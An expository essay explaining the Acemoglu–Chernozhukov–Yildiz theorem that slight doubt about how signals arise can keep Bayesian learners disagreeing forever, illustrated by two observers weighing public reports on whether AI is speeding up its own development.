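# Why shared evidence may never settle whether AI is speeding up its own development

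## Why shared evidence is expected to produce agreement

Bayesian learning is the mathematical theory of how a person should revise a belief as evidence comes in. A well-known result of the theory is that two people who start with different opinions, see the same evidence and revise by the same rule should end up agreeing, as long as the evidence keeps coming and bears on the question. Economists rely on this result when they assume that people who deal with one another share the same starting beliefs. However, *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves that a very small doubt about how the evidence arises can be enough to prevent agreement.

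People disagree about whether artificial intelligence is speeding up its own development. AI companies use their own systems to write software and to help with research, and outsiders see the results as test scores, company statements and papers. Suppose two observers, Ruth and Carl, read all the same reports, and will keep doing so each year for as long as anyone publishes them. Ruth doubts that AI is materially speeding up its own development, and Carl expects that it is. Must their views move closer together as the reports accumulate?

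### How evidence moves a belief

In the theory, the *state* is the fact in dispute. In state A, or *self-acceleration*, AI is materially speeding up its own development, and in state B it is not. A *signal* is a public observation that bears on the state, such as a new model's score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) or a company's figure for how much more its engineers produce. A person's *prior* is the probability she gives a state before seeing the signals, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards. Suppose Ruth's prior for A is 0.1 and Carl's is 0.9.

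The *likelihood* of a signal is its probability if a given state holds, whereas the posterior is the probability of the state given the signal. For example, a glowing productivity report might be very probable if A holds, and yet A might remain improbable after the report, because companies might publish nearly as many glowing reports if B holds. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable the signal is under one state than under the other. If a report has a probability of 0.8 under both A and B, the ratio is 1 and the report should not change anyone's mind.

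Bayes' rule, the rule by which both observers revise their beliefs, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of A are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, so Carl starts at 9 to 1 and Ruth starts at 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds of A = prior odds of A × likelihood ratio of A to B

or, in symbols,

P(A | signals) / P(B | signals) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(signals | A) / P(signals | B)).

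The statistician Leonard Savage wrote the rule in essentially this form in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972). It is appealing because it separates a person's prior beliefs from the evidence. Ruth and Carl have different prior odds, but if they agree about the likelihoods, they multiply those odds by the same number. If someone's prior for A is zero, no evidence can change it, because zero times any number is zero.

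### The standard case

Suppose that every signal is either favourable or unfavourable to self-acceleration. Each signal is favourable with probability 0.75 if A holds and 0.25 if B holds. The signals are independent given the state, so ten write-ups of a single product launch do not count as ten signals. Most importantly, Ruth and Carl both know all of this and disagree only about which state they are in.

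A favourable signal is three times more probable under A than under B (0.75 against 0.25), so it triples the odds of A. An unfavourable signal divides the odds by three. Since each unfavourable signal cancels one favourable signal, only the surplus counts. After 60 favourable signals in 100, the surplus is 60 − 40 = 20, and the likelihood ratio is 3 to the power 20, which is about 3.5 billion to one in favour of A. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, derives the general formula for any pair of probabilities that mirror each other in this way. Here is how the two posteriors for A develop if favourable signals arrive at a steady 60%:

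| Signals | Favourable | Likelihood ratio | Ruth's posterior | Carl's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.988 |
| 20 | 12 | 81 | 0.9 | 0.9986 |
| 50 | 30 | 59,049 | 0.9998 | 0.999998 |
| 100 | 60 | about 3.5 billion | short of 1 by about 3 in a billion | short of 1 by about 3 in 100 billion |

After ten signals, Ruth is undecided and Carl is nearly sure. After twenty, Ruth holds the view Carl started with. After a hundred, their views are practically the same.

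Carl and Ruth come to agree even though the evidence never shrinks the gap between their odds. Carl's odds start at 81 times Ruth's (9 divided by 1/9) and are still 81 times hers after a hundred signals or a million, because each signal multiplies both sets of odds by the same ratio. Their probabilities converge because both sets of odds become enormous, and at that size a factor of 81 is a difference of a few billionths in probability. Agreement therefore depends on the combined likelihood ratio growing without limit. If it stopped at 9, Ruth would stay at 0.5 and Carl at 0.988.

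### Savage's result

Savage proved that the ratio grows without limit under general conditions. If there are finitely many possible states, and the signals are independent given the state and follow the same probabilities each time, then a person who sees enough signals will almost certainly give the true state a probability close to 1.

The proof uses the fact that the likelihood ratio for a run of signals is the product of the ratios for the single signals, so its logarithm is a sum. Savage showed that if A is true, each signal adds a positive amount to that sum on average. In the example, a signal adds log 3 with probability 0.75 and subtracts log 3 with probability 0.25, for an average gain of half of log 3. The law of large numbers (averages over many independent trials settle near their expected value) then makes the sum grow in proportion to the number of signals. If A is true, 100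 signals will typically produce a ratio around 3 to the power 50, far more than the 3 to the power 20 in the table.

There are two exceptions, which Savage calls banal. Either a person has a prior of zero, or every signal is equally probable under both states and therefore irrelevant to the question.

Savage also pointed out that the person knows all this beforehand. Ruth can calculate, before the first report arrives, that the evidence will convince her of the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues build their definitions on this advance knowledge. *Asymptotic learning* means that a person is certain in advance that endless data will lead them to the true state. *Asymptotic agreement* means that both people are certain in advance that endless data will bring their posteriors together. Both hold in the standard case. If Ruth and Carl both arrive at the truth, they will agree, but for Ruth to be certain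 of this in advance, she has to be certain about Carl's learning as well as her own. She can be certain in this case because she knows that he reads the signals exactly as she does.

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues explain in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that critics of Savage's time complained that a statistics built on personal probabilities was too subjective for science. Savage replied by treating objectivity as agreement that arises from shared evidence. On this view, people may start with any beliefs short of absolute certainty, and the data will eventually outweigh their starting points. That would be reassuring for Ruth and Carl, who would not need to argue about their priors because another few years of reports would bring them to agree.

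### What identification requires

The result depends on a property that econometricians call *identification*, which means that each state produces long-run data that the other cannot. Here those data are the *long-run frequency* of favourable signals, which is their share of an endless sequence of signals. This frequency is 75% under A and 25% under B, so anyone who could see the whole sequence could tell which state holds from the frequency alone.

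Ruth and Carl can identify the true state without knowing the exact frequencies. Suppose they know only that favourable signals make up between 60% and 90% of the total under A and between 10% and 40% under B. The ranges do not overlap, so the long-run frequency still reveals the state, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that two people who share the same non-overlapping ranges will reach agreement. Agreement can fail when some frequency is possible under both states. In the extreme case, if companies issued favourable reports 75% of the time whether or not AI was speeding up its own development, a million reports would leave Ruth at 0.1 and Carl at 0.9.

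Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that individual learning also occurs with far more than two states, again provided that different states produce different data. Liang warns that this guarantee excludes any set of states to which the person's prior gives a total probability of zero. For example, a person who is certain of one value from the start will never learn any other value, even though the theorem still holds trivially for her.

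### Data that fit neither state

Ruth and Carl are certain that the long-run frequency is either 75% or 25%, but they have just seen 60%, which matches neither. If A is true, 60 or fewer favourable signals in 100 should turn up only about 7 times in 10,000. If B is true, the probability of exactly 60 is around one in ten trillion. Bayes' rule compares how probable the result is under each state, and exactly 60 is billions of times more probable under A. Both observers therefore conclude that A holds and that they happened to see an unlucky batch of signals.

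More data make the problem worse, so a small sample doesn't explain it. Suppose that the frequency stays at 60% and the number of signals rises to 1,000. The count of 600 is now about eleven standard deviations below the 750 that A predicts, which is too far to blame on luck. But the likelihood ratio has risen to 3 to the power 200, a number with 96 digits, so Ruth and Carl are more certain of A than ever. They will also go on expecting three quarters of future signals to be favourable, however long the actual share stays at 60%. Even a frequency of 51% would produce the same kind of certainty, because 510 favourable signals in 1,000 have a surplus of 20, as 60 in 100 do, and give the same likelihood ratio of 3.5 billion to one.

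Acemoglu and colleagues regard this as a serious defect of the standard case, because the agreement it predicts depends on people never questioning their model, even when the data are increasingly inconsistent with it. In practice, they argue, someone faced with overwhelming evidence against her assumptions would revise them. Ruth might start to wonder whether favourable reports mean what she thought they meant. But she began by giving a probability of exactly zero to every frequency other than 75% and 25%, so Bayes' rule leaves her no way to act on the suspicion. Their proof answers whether replacing those zeros with tiny positive probabilities is harmless.

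### Two related theorems

People who expect shared evidence to settle disputes often have one of two other theorems in mind. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved one of them in 1962. It shows that if two people agree about which events are impossible, their predictions about the whole future of a sequence converge as they both watch it. In QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on the theorem, a sceptic and an optimist watch the same coin. The sceptic starts by giving heads a probability of about 0.11 and the optimist about 0.89, and they end with nearly the same forecast.

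This is a strong result, but it concerns future signals and not the state behind them. Ruth and Carl could both come to predict that 60% of future reports will be favourable and still disagree about whether to expect 60% if AI is speeding up its own development. Agreement about future flips is enough for gamblers betting on a coin, but people who want to know what is happening inside AI development need the reports only as evidence of it.

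The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the other theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people have seen different private information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

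Ruth and Carl, by contrast, have the same information and different priors, so they can know each other's views and keep disagreeing without contradicting Aumann. (Even a common prior is not quite enough. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that Aumann's proof relies on several unstated assumptions, including that it is common knowledge between the two people that each updates the prior by conditioning on what they learn.) Ruth and Carl's prospects of agreement therefore depend on Savage's result, and so on their shared certainty that the two frequencies are 75% and 25%.

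## How slight doubt about signals can make disagreement permanent

Suppose Ruth and Carl become slightly less certain about the two frequencies. Ruth still thinks that about 75% of reports will be favourable if AI is speeding up its own development, but she admits that companies might publish favourable reports at almost any rate, whether or not AI is doing so. Carl admits the same. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that doubt of this kind, however slight, can keep two people disagreeing for ever, no matter how much evidence they share.

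A case with only two possible frequencies shows how this can happen. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, the first version of their paper, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) describe two people who think that the share of favourable signals could be 70% or 30% under either state, but that a different rate is likelier under each. Suppose that Ruth and Carl both give the 70% rate a probability of 0.9 if A holds and 0.1 if B holds. Reports then arrive for ever, and 70% of them are favourable. Ruth and Carl learn the frequency exactly, but it is only nine times as probable under A as under B, so their likelihood ratio stops at nine however many reports arrive. With their earlier priors, their probabilities for A never get past 0.5 and 0.988, which they had reached after ten signals in the standard case.

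### The model

In the 2016 model, two people watch the same endless sequence of public signals. Each has a prior for A strictly between 0 and 1, and the two priors may differ. As in the standard case, the signals are independent given the state, and each has the same probability of being favourable. However, neither person knows that probability, which equals the long-run frequency of favourable signals and is written ρ (rho) below.

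Two curves, f_A and f_B, describe each person's doubt. The curve f_A shows how she spreads her probability over the possible frequencies if A holds, and f_B does the same for B. Each curve is a probability density, which means that the area under it between any two frequencies is the probability that the true frequency lies between them. Ruth's f_A, for example, is very tall near 0.75 and very low everywhere else. In the standard case, it would be a single spike and zero everywhere else.

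The main assumption is *full support*, which means that a person does not rule out any long-run frequency under any state. The curves may come arbitrarily close to zero but never touch it. Ruth therefore has to allow that favourable reports might be more common when AI is not speeding up its own development than when it is. She may think this extremely unlikely, but she is no longer completely sure which state a signal favours.

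Ruth and Carl know each other's priors and curves, but neither treats the other's opinion as evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues leave out this kind of learning to find out whether shared observations are enough to produce agreement. They also assume that the order of the signals carries no information, so ten unfavourable reports followed by ten favourable ones mean the same as the reverse. That is a strong simplification for reports about a technology that changes every few months.

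### What endless data leave undecided

Lemma 1 of the paper gives the belief that a person reaches in the limit. Suppose that r of the first n signals are favourable. If Ruth knew that the frequency was p, the probability of the exact sequence she saw would be p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r). She doesn't know the frequency, so she averages this expression over all the possible ones, weighting each by the height of her curve:

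P(signals | A) = ∫ p^r (1 − p)^(n − r) f_A(p) dp

The integral runs from 0 to 1. For state B she does the same with f_B.

The expression p^r (1 − p)^(n − r) has a single peak at p = r/n, and the peak becomes narrower as signals accumulate. If 75% of signals are favourable, its standard deviation is about 0.043 after 100 signals, 0.0043 after 10,000 and 0.00043 after a million. Ruth's average therefore covers a thinner and thinner slice of her curve, until only the height of the curve at ρ matters. (The proof takes this step from Doob's theorem on Bayesian learning.) The area under the peak is the same for both states, so it cancels when she divides one average by the other. As the number of signals grows,

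P(signals | B) / P(signals | A) → f_B(ρ) / f_A(ρ)

If π_A and π_B are a person's priors for the two states, Bayes' rule then gives

limiting posterior of A = 1 / (1 + (π_B / π_A) × f_B(ρ) / f_A(ρ))

This is the odds rule in another form. The odds of A end at the prior odds multiplied by f_A(ρ)/f_B(ρ).

Under full support both heights are finite and above zero, so their ratio is finite, whereas in the standard case the likelihood ratio grows without limit. The signals stop adding to the ratio here because Ruth is using them to learn both the frequency and the state. Once she has learned that the frequency is 0.75, the next report has a 0.75 probability of being favourable under both A and B, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence about the state. In effect, the endless sequence is a single observation, the number ρ, and Ruth can only compare how probable that number was under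 each state.

Ruth and Carl both end up giving the next report a probability of ρ of being favourable, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem leads one to expect. Liang gives an extreme case in which such agreement does not settle whether A or B is true. In it, every signal is favourable forever, which would happen if A were true and the signals were always right, or if B were true and the signals were always wrong. Everyone is sure that the next signal will be favourable, but no number of further signals can show which explanation is correct.

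Gathering their own evidence wouldn't necessarily help Ruth and Carl either. Acemoglu and colleagues note that letting people influence what information they receive doesn't solve the problem unless it restores identification.

Lemma 1 implies that nobody ever becomes completely certain of the state, and that two people end with exactly the same belief only by coincidence. Even if Ruth and Carl have identical curves, they multiply different prior odds by the same finite number, so their beliefs never become exactly equal.

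This is still a weak result. If the ratio at ρ is ten million to one, Ruth and Carl will both be practically certain, and nobody would care about the remaining difference. One would naturally expect people with very little doubt about the signals to end up with very little disagreement.

### A numerical example

Acemoglu and colleagues show that this expectation is wrong with an example that needs only arithmetic. Ruth's prior for A is now 1/3 and Carl's is 2/3. Ruth expects 75% of reports to be favourable if A holds and 25% if B holds. Carl expects 73% if A holds and 27% if B holds. Both allow the actual frequency to fall within a band of width λ = 0.01 around the one they expect. They also assign a probability of ε = 0.01 to the reports being uninformative, in which case the frequency could be anything from 0 to 1.

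A person's curve then has a height of 0.01 almost everywhere, because she spreads the probability of 0.01 evenly over the whole range. Inside the band she adds the remaining 0.99, squeezed into a width of 0.01, and the height becomes 0.01 + 0.99/0.01 = 99.01. The curve is thus 9,901 times taller inside the band than outside it. (The sudden steps at the edges break the rule that the curves are continuous, but Acemoglu and colleagues point out that one can smooth them without losing the disagreement on which the example turns.)

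Suppose the long-run frequency turns out to be 0.75. This is inside Ruth's band for A and outside her band for B, so the ratio f_B/f_A is 1/9,901. Her prior odds against A were 2 to 1, and her posterior for A is 1/(1 + 2/9,901), or about 0.9998. Carl's bands run from 0.725 to 0.735 for A and from 0.265 to 0.275 for B, and 0.75 is in neither. Both his curves have a height of 0.01 there, so his ratio is 1. He therefore treats even endless evidence as uninformative, and his posterior stays at his prior, 2/3.

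| Long-run frequency | Ruth's posterior for A | Carl's posterior for A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9998 | 0.6667 | 0.333 |
| 0.73 | 0.3333 | 0.99995 | 0.667 |
| 0.27 | 0.3333 | 0.0002 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.00005 | 0.6667 | 0.667 |
| Outside all four bands | 0.3333 | 0.6667 | 0.333 |

At a frequency of 0.73 they change places, with Carl nearly certain of A and Ruth still at 1/3. The table covers every possible case, and in none of them is the final gap between Ruth and Carl noticeably smaller than the initial gap of 1/3.

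They can both work this out before the first report arrives. Ruth is 99% sure that the frequency will land in her band for the true state, and so that she will learn the truth. She sees only a 2 in 10,000 chance that it will land in either of Carl's bands, so she expects him to stay at 2/3 for ever. Carl expects to learn the truth himself and expects Ruth to stay at 1/3.

Ruth can also calculate how far apart she expects them to end up. If A is true, which she gives a probability of 1/3, she will end near 1 and Carl at 2/3, a difference of 1/3. If B is true, she will end near 0 and Carl at 2/3, a difference of 2/3. The weighted average is 5/9, so she expects the evidence to push them further apart than they are today. Under Savage's assumptions, she would expect Carl to learn more than she does, because she thinks he starts further from the truth. Here she expects to learn more than he does,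 because she thinks he is wrong about what the reports should look like.

### Why both doubt and a difference are needed

The example contains doubt about the signals and a difference in how the two people interpret them. Either one alone would do little harm.

In the case without doubt, Ruth is certain of 75% and 25%, and Carl is certain of 73% and 27%. They see 75 favourable reports in 100. This is slightly more than Carl expected under A, but like anyone in the standard case he attributes the excess to luck. Each surplus favourable report multiplies his odds on A by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, so the surplus of 50 multiplies them by roughly 4 followed by 21 zeros. He becomes as certain of A as Ruth does. People who are sure of their interpretations can disagree about the exact frequencies and still agree about the state.

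If Ruth and Carl again have slight doubt about the signals, but both expect 75% and 25%, a long-run frequency of 0.75 multiplies each one's odds of A by 9,901. Ruth ends at 0.9998 and Carl at 0.99995, so they agree for practical purposes. Their probabilities stay one third apart if the frequency falls outside their bands, but both give this only about a 1% chance, and that chance falls as their doubt shrinks.

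When both ingredients are present, they can be tiny. Suppose that Ruth expects 75.01% and Carl 74.99%, that their bands are 0.0001 wide, and that the probability of uninformative reports is also 0.0001. Rounded to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, both expect 75.0%. Yet at a frequency of 0.7501, Ruth's posterior is within a few hundred-millionths of 1, while Carl's is still 2/3 because 0.7501 lies just outside his band. Ruth is now 99.99% sure that she will learn the truth, and she gives Carl a chance of about 2 in 100 million of doing so. The disagreement survives because the gap between their expected frequencies is still larger than the width of the bands.

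### Learning survives small doubt, and agreement may not

Theorems 1 and 2 of the paper generalize these findings. They concern a series of models that approach a standard model, in which everyone is certain of the frequencies, as doubt decreases from each model to the next.

Theorem 1 supports Savage. As doubt shrinks to nothing, the probability that each person gives to becoming nearly certain of the true state rises to 1, provided that she expects different frequencies under different states. If A is true, Ruth could fail to learn it in two ways. The frequency could fall well away from 0.75, which becomes ever less probable as her doubt shrinks. Or it could fall near 0.75 but at a point where f_B is not much smaller than f_A, say at least a hundredth of it, so that the evidence doesn't persuade her. At every such point f_A is at most 100 times f_B, so the total probability of these points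 under A is at most 100 times their probability under B. The probability that Ruth gives to frequencies near 0.75 under B shrinks to nothing as her doubt does, so 100 times that probability does too.

In the numerical example, the band around 0.75 has a probability of 0.0001 under B, so the unpersuasive frequencies inside it have a probability of at most 0.01 under A. The frequency has a 0.0099 chance of falling outside the band, so the total risk that Ruth does not find the evidence persuasive is at most 2%.

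By Theorem 2, one can add doubt to any standard model, as little as one likes, in a way that makes both people almost certain that they will end up with substantially different beliefs. This holds for any finite number of states and types of signal, even if Ruth and Carl expect exactly the same frequencies in the standard model. If their priors differ, the gap between their beliefs stays above a fixed size at every long-run frequency, including those that neither of them expects.

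The proof constructs the doubt in the same way as the example. Each person has a narrow band for each state, close to the standard frequency, and a very low, flat curve everywhere else. None of the bands overlap. When the frequency falls in one of Ruth's bands, she becomes nearly certain of the state, while Carl's curves are equally low for every state, so he keeps his prior. The difference between their beliefs in the true state is therefore close to 1 minus Carl's prior for that state, however narrow the bands are. As the bands narrow, Ruth's confidence that the frequency will fall in one of her own bands rises towards 1.

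Even people with the same prior can expect to disagree. If Ruth and Carl both began at 1/2, Ruth would expect to end near certainty while Carl stayed at 1/2. Both would be almost sure that their probabilities would end up about 1/2 apart.

A person can expect to learn without expecting agreement because the two expectations depend on different parts of her beliefs. To expect to learn, Ruth needs only to trust her own view of which frequencies are likely. To expect agreement, she also has to know what Carl would conclude at those frequencies, which he may have thought very improbable. His conclusion then depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities, which can be 1 or a million. The size of these probabilities doesn't affect Ruth's own learning. In the standard model they are exactly zero, and Carl attributes what he sees to luck, which leads him to the same conclusion as Ruth.

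How much disagreement remains depends largely on how quickly a person's curves fall away from the frequencies she expects. Theorem 2 shows that a damaging kind of doubt exists near every standard model, but it doesn't show that people's actual doubts are of that kind. In the numerical example, Ruth expected 75% favourable reports under A and 25% under B. She sees 73% and concludes that the reports are worthless as evidence, but many people in her place would think 73% close enough to 75% to favour A. If she thought 73% ten times more probable under A than under B, her probability for A would end at 0.83 and Carl's at 0.99995, which is still a noticeable disagreement. If she thought it a thousand times more probable, hers would end at 0.998, and the disagreement would almost vanish.

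### Why a sensible person may stop trusting a signal

A more basic objection to the example is that if favourable reports are evidence for A, a larger share of them should never make Ruth less confident of A. Yet she is nearly certain of A when 75% of reports are favourable and returns to her prior of 1/3 when 90% are.

Acemoglu and colleagues answer with the example of inspectors who suspect that a country has a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence of a programme, and residue at three sites would probably look like proof. But if the inspectors found residue everywhere they looked, in every part of the country, they would start to suspect that their instruments were faulty, or were reacting to some other compound or to a feature of the local geography, rather than conclude that every building held a nuclear facility. The additional findings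 would weaken the case for a programme, because they fit a real programme no better than they fit a broken detector.

They make the same point with the example of a university president deciding on a promotion. The candidate's department head tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work, and the candidate has three papers in it. Two more would make her keener to promote the candidate, but 2,000 more would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal. Before opening the file, she would have given almost no probability to such a long record, but once she sees it, she has to ask which explanation is the least improbable.

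These examples show why Ruth's return to her prior can be reasonable, and they also suggest how disagreement arises. Two inspectors may have different ideas of how much residue a real programme would leave. As the reported level rises, one of them will start to doubt the instruments before the other does, so at some levels one will see strong evidence of a programme while the other suspects a faulty reading. The paper also suggests that an economist who believes an effect is small will tend to judge a study that finds a large one unreliable. This can happen without anyone being biased or careless.

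The reply doesn't cover every situation, because for some signals it is hard to think of a reason why a higher frequency should be weaker evidence for A. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a weaker result for those cases. Even if a higher frequency never lowers anyone's belief in A, agreement can still fail, but each person then expects disagreement in only one of the two states.

### Waiting instead of trading

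A person who expects someone else to remain unpersuaded may act differently today. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with a market for a single asset. Suppose Ruth owns an asset that will pay one dollar if A is true and nothing if B is true. With their priors of 1/3 and 2/3 that A is true, it is worth 33 cents to her and 67 cents to Carl, so he would like to buy it. They can trade today, or after both have seen the endless sequence of signals but before the asset pays out. Carl makes the offers, and Ruth can only accept or refuse.

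In the standard model, Carl and Ruth trade at once. Both are certain that the signals will bring them to the same belief, so the price will later be either one dollar or zero, and Carl has nothing to gain by waiting. He offers 33 cents today, the least Ruth will take. Because he expects a payoff of about 67 cents, his expected gain is about 33 cents (figures are rounded).

With slight doubt about the signals, Carl expects to learn the state himself and expects Ruth to stay at 1/3. If A is true, he can then pay her 33 cents for an asset he knows is worth a dollar, gaining 67 cents. If B is true, he won't buy. Since he gives A a probability of 2/3, waiting is worth about 44 cents to him, compared with the 33 cents he could gain by trading now. The extra 11 cents comes from not buying a worthless asset if B is true. Ruth won't accept less than 33 cents today because the asset is worth that much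 to her, so they can't agree on a price today.

Economists have usually expected public information to bring beliefs together. In earlier models, traders with different priors speculated before it arrived, while they still disagreed, and were less likely to trade afterward. Carl instead waits for the public information because he expects it to convince him and leave Ruth's view unchanged.

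## When the disagreement is large, small or slow to appear

In the example with bands, Carl expects 73% of reports to be favourable if AI is speeding up its own development. If the long-run frequency is 73.4%, he becomes nearly certain that it is, but at 73.6% he treats the reports as worthless. Few people's doubts set in so abruptly. If Carl's curves fall away smoothly, his disagreement with Ruth can be large, negligible or very slow to appear.

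### Whether one person's expected result convinces the other

Suppose A is true and Ruth was right about the reports, so the long-run frequency is close to the one she expected and she becomes nearly certain of A. Carl's final odds on A are his prior odds multiplied by f_A/f_B, the ratio of his two curves at the frequency Ruth expected. In Theorem 4, Acemoglu and colleagues track this ratio across a series of models in which everyone's doubt about the reports shrinks towards zero. If the ratio grows without limit, Ruth can be almost sure that Carl will become nearly certain too. If it levels off at a finite number, Carl will never be practically certain of A, however slight his doubt about the reports.

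The same test applies to Ruth at the frequency Carl expects, and to both of them if B is true. As their doubt shrinks, Ruth and Carl will still agree only if the evidence for the true state grows without limit in all these cases. If it levels off in all of them, both become almost certain that a gap of at least some fixed size will remain.

The theorem requires what mathematicians call uniform convergence. Near the frequency Ruth expects, Carl's ratio must approach its limit at the same pace everywhere, so that a tiny change in the frequency cannot overturn his conclusion. The bands violate this condition because a tiny step across an edge changes his ratio from 9,901 to 1, and shrinking the doubt makes the jump larger.

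Without the condition, the limit of the ratio doesn't reliably show whether two people will agree. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example in which two people agree because their curves are identical, even though the limiting ratio is 1 at every frequency, which would normally mean that nobody learns anything. In a second example, the two disagree although the limiting ratio is infinite. Each person has a narrow margin of frequencies around her band that she thinks equally improbable under both states, and the other person's band lies inside that margin.

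### Thick and thin tails

The condition holds in a simple model that Acemoglu and colleagues use as their main illustration. Each person's doubt keeps the same shape and changes only in scale. The true frequency equals the expected frequency plus an error, typically of about 1/m, where m grows as doubt shrinks. A typical error is about ten percentage points at m = 10 and about one at m = 100.

Suppose Ruth expects 90% of reports to be favourable under A and 10% under B, while Carl expects 60% and 40%. Both start by giving A a probability of 1/2. A is true, and 90% of reports turn out to be favourable. That is 30 points from Carl's forecast under A and 50 points from his forecast under B, so the reports favour A. How strongly they favour it depends on the tail of his probability curve, the part far from its peak.

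If Carl's curve is a normal distribution (a bell curve), its height z standard deviations from the peak is proportional to e^(−z²/2). At m = 10 his standard deviation is ten points, and the errors are 3 standard deviations under A and 5 under B. The ratio f_B/f_A is e^(−8), or about 0.0003, so the result is about 3,000 times more probable under A than under B. At m = 20 the errors are 6 and 10 standard deviations, and the result is about 80 trillion times more probable under A. Although the 90% astonishes Carl, he becomes as sure of A as Ruth is.

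Now suppose the tail falls as a power of the error, as in the Pareto distribution. With a power of α = 2, doubling the error divides the height of the curve by four, so the result is (50/30)², or about 2.8, times as probable under A. Shrinking the doubt multiplies both errors, measured relative to the typical error, by the same factor. That factor cancels, so the ratio stays at about 2.8 for every m, and Carl ends at 0.74.

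The table shows Carl's final probability for A after endless reports, 90% of them favourable. It compares the normal distribution with a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, whose tail also falls as a power law with exponent 2.

| Typical error (1/m) | Carl, normal curve | Carl, t-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 10 points | 0.9997 | 0.72 |
| 1 point | 1 for practical purposes | 0.74 |

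In general, agreement returns as doubt shrinks if the tails fall faster than any power, as in the normal and exponential distributions. If the tails fall as a power, as in the Pareto and t-distributions, agreement does not return when the two people expect different frequencies.

Tails of the second kind arise naturally when people are unsure of their own models. A normal distribution becomes a t-distribution when its variance is unknown, meaning that one doesn't know how large errors tend to be. If Carl is in this position and misses by 30 points, he may suspect that his errors can be large, and once he accepts this, the miss is no longer extraordinary. A miss of 50 points would look ordinary too if his errors were larger still. He can therefore explain the 90% under either state by concluding that he misjudged the reports, and B requires him to have misjudged them only somewhat more than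 A does.

As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, Carl is thus learning about his model as well as the state from the reports. Few readers of company reports on AI could say how far off their expectations are likely to be, so thick tails probably describe their beliefs better.

The published article contains two slips. A two-line summary on page 208 reverses the cases, with polynomial tails preserving agreement and exponential tails destroying it. The derivation above the summary and the explanation below it both give the opposite. Acemoglu and colleagues also have the result the right way round in a corollary of their 2006 version and in the abstract of a 2008 draft. The introduction, like both earlier versions, wrongly lists the log-normal distribution among those with polynomial tails. Its tail falls faster than any power, but so slowly that f_B/f_A in the example would still be about 0.03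 at m = 1,000 with a standard log-normal tail.

Tail thickness also matters in other models of learning. In *Learning about informativeness* (2024), people with private signals try to find out whether the source of those signals is informative. When signals are normally distributed and the uninformative ones are centred between the two informative cases, people are sure to find out only if the uninformative signals are more widely spread than the informative ones.

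### How much disagreement remains

A gap that never vanishes can still be too small to matter. Let y be the distance between the frequencies that Ruth and Carl expect under A, and let x be the distance from the frequency that one of them expects under A to the frequency that the other expects under B. With Pareto tails and equal priors, Acemoglu and colleagues derive the limiting gap between their beliefs:

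gap = y^α / (x^α + y^α)

When α = 2, expected frequencies of 90% and 60% give y = 0.3, x = 0.5 and a gap of 0.09/0.34, or about 0.26. Frequencies of 75% and 70% give y = 0.05, x = 0.45 and a gap of about 0.01. The 75% and 73% of the band example give a gap of about 0.002, whereas the bands themselves would leave two people with equal priors about 1/2 apart.

The gap also depends on the power α. For the 90% and 60% pair, raising α from 2 to 4 reduces the gap from 0.26 to 0.11, and α = 10 reduces it to less than 0.01. Even at α = 10 the tails are polynomial, so agreement still fails in the sense of the theorem.

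Different priors increase the gap. Suppose Ruth starts at 1/3 and Carl at 2/3, and the reports match Carl's expectation under A. If Carl expects 60% and Ruth expects 90%, Ruth ends at 0.58 and Carl is nearly certain, a gap of 0.42. If Carl expects 70% and Ruth expects 75%, Ruth ends at 0.98.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2006. If the limiting ratio varies smoothly with the frequency, and doubt about the reports is small, two people can have a large lasting disagreement only if they expect very different frequencies. Ruth and Carl would have to disagree considerably about what company reports would look like if AI were speeding up its own development. In the band example, the difference between 75.01% and 74.99% is enough.

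### When more favourable reports never count against A

With thick tails, as with bands, too many favourable reports can make a person less confident of A. Someone who has Pareto tails with α = 2, gives A a starting probability of 1/2 and expects 75% of reports to be favourable if A is true will become nearly certain of A if 75% are favourable. If every report is favourable, she ends with a probability of only 0.9. Theorem 3 addresses whether the failure of agreement depends on this reversal.

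Acemoglu and colleagues construct a model in which a higher frequency of favourable reports never lowers anyone's belief in A. In one version, Ruth expects 76% of reports to be favourable under A and 26% under B, while Carl expects 74% and 24%. Ruth accepts A at 75.5% or more and B at 26.5% or less; Carl accepts A at 73.5% or more and B at 24.5% or less. Between their own two limits, each keeps their prior.

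If 74% of reports are favourable, Carl is nearly certain of A, while Ruth's probability for A stays at 1/3. If 26% are favourable, Ruth is nearly certain of B, while Carl's probability for A stays at 2/3. Their probabilities for A differ by about 2/3 in both cases, so they can fail to agree without any reversal.

However, the failure is weaker than before. Ruth expects 76% if A is true, and she knows that 76% would convince Carl too, because he needs less evidence for A than she does. She therefore expects them to disagree only if B is true, which she gives a probability of 2/3. Carl expects them to disagree only if A is true, and he gives that a probability of 2/3. In the original example, each was about 99% sure of a lasting disagreement.

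Acemoglu and colleagues showed in 2006 that two people will eventually agree completely if both are certain that more than half of reports would be favourable under A and fewer than half under B, even if they differ about everything else. Ruth and Carl do not meet this condition in the model of Theorem 3, because each still gives a tiny probability to, say, 80% of reports being favourable under B.

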